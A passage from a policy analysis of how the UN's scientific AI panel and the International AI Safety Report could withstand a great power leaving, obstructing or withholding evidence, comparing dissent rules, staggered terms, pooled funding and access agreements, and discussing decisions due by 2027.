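A dissent rule lets an unhappy government object without blocking the report or leaving. In 2024, Ireland's representative used the interim Safety Report's dissent rule to record a concern that the report's general tone was "excessively negative". This did the report little harm, since readers could see both the objection and the evidence.

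Morse and colleagues would go further and have the experts include all credible positions on an issue. That would address the complaint that the Panel's July report plays down disagreement. It would also lead to arguments about which positions are credible, and a government could promote a weak position to make a finding look doubtful. The Panel could limit this by accepting only dissents that cite evidence.

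The rules could also require the writers to list the test results they asked for but did not receive, so that readers would know not to take a government's silence as good news.

### Staggered terms

The terms of all 40 Panel members end on 11 February 2029. If the General Assembly rejected or delayed the next list, the Panel would have no members. With staggered terms, the Assembly would replace 13 or 14 members each year, so a failed vote would leave at least 26 in place.

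But the Assembly would then vote every year instead of every three, giving an obstructive state three times as many chances to interfere. Each year would also bring new members who had never written a report. Morse and colleagues expected some experts to drop out after a short time anyway, and suggested attaching an experienced institution to each working group. Staggering would not help if the Assembly chose not to renew the Panel, a decision it may take well before 2029.

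### Agreements on access to evidence

Access agreements are the only design aimed mainly at withheld evidence. Pouget and colleagues suggested "trusted intermediaries", which would collect data from companies and remove or combine sensitive details before publication. They thought safety institutes were well placed to do this. Morse and colleagues proposed an industry council that would meet the Panel's experts at least three times a year. They also wanted Britain's institute to help lead the Panel's work on risk, which would have linked the Panel to the Safety Report.

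For example, four developers might give an institute their models' results on the same biological test. The institute could tell the Panel that two of the four models had exceeded a danger threshold, without naming them or describing the test. The Panel would learn something it could not have found in published research, though outsiders would have to trust the institute.

Companies would still decide much of what to share, and they might expect gentler treatment in return. At the July discussion hosted by Brookings, participants said outsiders know little about how developers manage risks internally beyond what the companies publish. The participants suggested separating what companies should tell the public from what they should show only to evaluators. An agreement that listed the required tests in advance would make it harder for companies to disclose selectively.

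Such agreements could survive a US withdrawal because they would be with the companies rather than the government. They would fail if the US government prohibited sharing, which is a realistic danger given that the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in 2026.

### How the designs compare

| Design | A great power leaves | It stays and obstructs | It withholds new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
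| Expert control | Works. The 2026 Safety Report came out without American backing. | Protects the text but not the mandate or budget | No help |
| Two assessments | Works if they have different sponsors | Works unless the state can stall both | Little help, since both lack the same evidence |
| Pooled funding | Replaces most of the lost money | Works if spending needs no yearly vote | Can pay for tests of openly released models |
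| Dissent rules | May give the state a reason to stay | Offers a footnote in place of a veto | Can show readers what is missing |
| Staggered terms | Little effect | Limits the damage from one failed vote but adds more votes | No help |
| Access agreements | Work while companies cooperate | Work unless the state puts pressure on companies | Partial help, unless the state bans sharing |

Using several of these together would protect the sponsors fairly well against a departure, less well against obstruction, and poorly against the loss of evidence. If China withheld evidence, the damage would probably be smaller than if the United States did, because Chinese companies publish many of their strongest models and anyone can test those.

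Most of these protections make the assessment less dependent on governments, which may also make governments less likely to use it. A fully insulated report could survive every withdrawal but have few readers in government. Pouget and colleagues valued the IPCC's consensus-building partly because the officials who take part go on to work in other forums and on domestic policy. Tony Oweke, in the Council on Foreign Relations article, warned that such institutions "lose authority and wither" when the balance between science and politics fails.

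Giving governments more say at some stages than at others makes the trade-off less severe. They could help choose the questions and debate the published answers, while the experts kept control of the wording. The UN process already works roughly like this, with the Global Dialogue as the place for debate. If the Dialogue ended, the Panel would be just as independent but would lose its main audience.

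### One chair for two reports

Having two assessments is most useful if the same event is unlikely to stop both. They have different sponsors, so a British budget cut would not close the UN Panel, and a vote in New York would not end the Safety Report. But Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, several Panel members worked on the Safety Report, and both rely on many of the same published tests.

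Shared risks can make it much more likely that two bodies both close. Suppose, as an invented example, that each has a 20% chance of closing within three years. If the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing both is 4%. Now suppose each body's total risk is still 20%, but this includes a 10% chance of an event that closes both. If the other causes are unrelated, the chance of losing both rises to about 11%.

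Both the Panel and the Safety Report could survive Bengio's departure. The Panel would still have its other co-chair, Maria Ressa. The Safety Report depends more on Bengio, because its chair has the final say. An attack on his reputation might do more damage than his departure, since a hostile government could use one accusation of bias against both reports.

His double role also has advantages. He can prevent some duplicated work, and the Safety Report's narrower scope in 2026 partly reflects the UN Panel's broader one. Pouget and colleagues recommended sharing advisers, experts or staff for similar reasons.

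But the overlap makes agreement between the two reports less convincing. Participants in the Brookings discussion saw the reports' shared list of risks, including biosecurity and job losses, as a sign that views were converging. The sign would be stronger if different people had reached the same conclusions from different evidence. The Safety Report's sponsors could appoint a co-chair who does not sit on the UN Panel, which would keep Bengio's link between the bodies and give the report someone who could take over from him.

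### Decisions due by the end of 2027

#### A new Secretary-General

António Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, and the Security Council has not agreed on a successor. Its tenth straw poll, on 30 November, also failed, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). The Straits Times' *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* (2026) reports that contingency plans include appointing an acting chief or extending Guterres's term.

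The appointment of a new Secretary-General matters to the Panel because the holder of that office proposed its members and directs the UN staff who support it. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice critical. A new Secretary-General can't abolish the Global Dialogue, since the General Assembly created it, but could give it a low priority, as Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out.

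The United States and China can each veto a candidate for Secretary-General. This gives them some influence over whoever draws up the next list of experts, though neither can veto the list itself. There is no public evidence that either has cast its votes with the Panel in mind.

#### The last planned Global Dialogue

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and the founding resolution provides for no later session. The UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will be the co-chairs. According to the Center on International Cooperation at New York University, they must hold consultations so that governments can "agree on common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance (*Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026). The results will go to a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

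That is more than the first Dialogue had to achieve. Its co-chairs reported that governments still disagreed about the scope, priorities and institutions of AI governance. The centre's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) observes that including every country gives the process its legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on more than the lowest common denominator. A vague text in May would still be better for the Panel than a collapse, because governments would find it easier to extend a forum that had produced something.

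If the General Assembly doesn't extend the Dialogue, the Panel's members will serve until February 2029 but have no Dialogue where they can present their 2028 report. The Panel's co-chairs could still brief the Assembly up to twice a year, but companies and civil society groups have no seats there. The Assembly could avoid this by renewing the Panel and the Dialogue together, with the same end date.

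#### Guterres's framework on AI risk

At the Bridgetown summit on 23 November 2026, Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", with independent oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The UN's news service, in a story carried by allAfrica, quoted him asking them only to "begin discussions". He wanted the framework to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. Xinhua reported that he also called for more openness about serious incidents and near misses.

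In a story carried by the Express Tribune, Agence France-Presse called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead. Trump's opposition to robust regulation supports that view, and Guterres will be out of office for almost all of the year he asked for. Governments might still agree on something modest, such as a common form for reporting incidents.

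The policy framework could help or harm the assessments. Incident reports and independent evaluations would give the experts evidence they now lack, but binding limits tied to the Panel's findings could set off disputes like the one over the 1958 report on nuclear testing. Governments could reduce this danger by having a separate body set the limits. Guterres's deadline falls during the Assembly session that may decide the Panel's future, so a government could demand a weaker framework in exchange for supporting the Panel's renewal.

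### Is a coalition enough without the United States?

The main argument for American engagement is access to evidence, because none of the designs gives an international panel a right to the results of American tests on unreleased models. Even a perfect report would do little to reduce risk if the government with authority over most frontier developers ignored it. The participants in the Brookings discussion agreed that American engagement would improve any multilateral forum's chances of progress.

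Supporters of a coalition can reply that an assessment mostly reviews published research, and that other countries can supply the experts, modest funding and sponsors this requires. Britain already provides much of the Safety Report's staff. Chatham House considers Britain well placed to rally middle powers because it has a strong base in AI safety research, talks to both Washington and Beijing, and has links to many developing countries through the Commonwealth.

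Some American evidence would remain available too. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, has public reporting provisions covering four categories of risk, and later editions of the Safety Report could use what companies disclose under them. According to Brookings, the provisions draw partly on the report, so it has already had some influence on American law without federal backing.

Members of a coalition would also disagree with each other about policy. Britain and France, for example, had not signed the Finnish-Norwegian call by 20 November. But countries that disagree about mandatory testing can still pay for the same scientific report.

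A coalition could probably keep both assessments going, and its members could use the findings in their own laws, purchases and safety tests. It could not find out what American officials learn from unreleased models, so its reports would be weakest on the newest systems. If Britain and the EU jointly made testing before release a condition of sale, the coalition could get some of that evidence itself, though companies might then release their models later in Europe.
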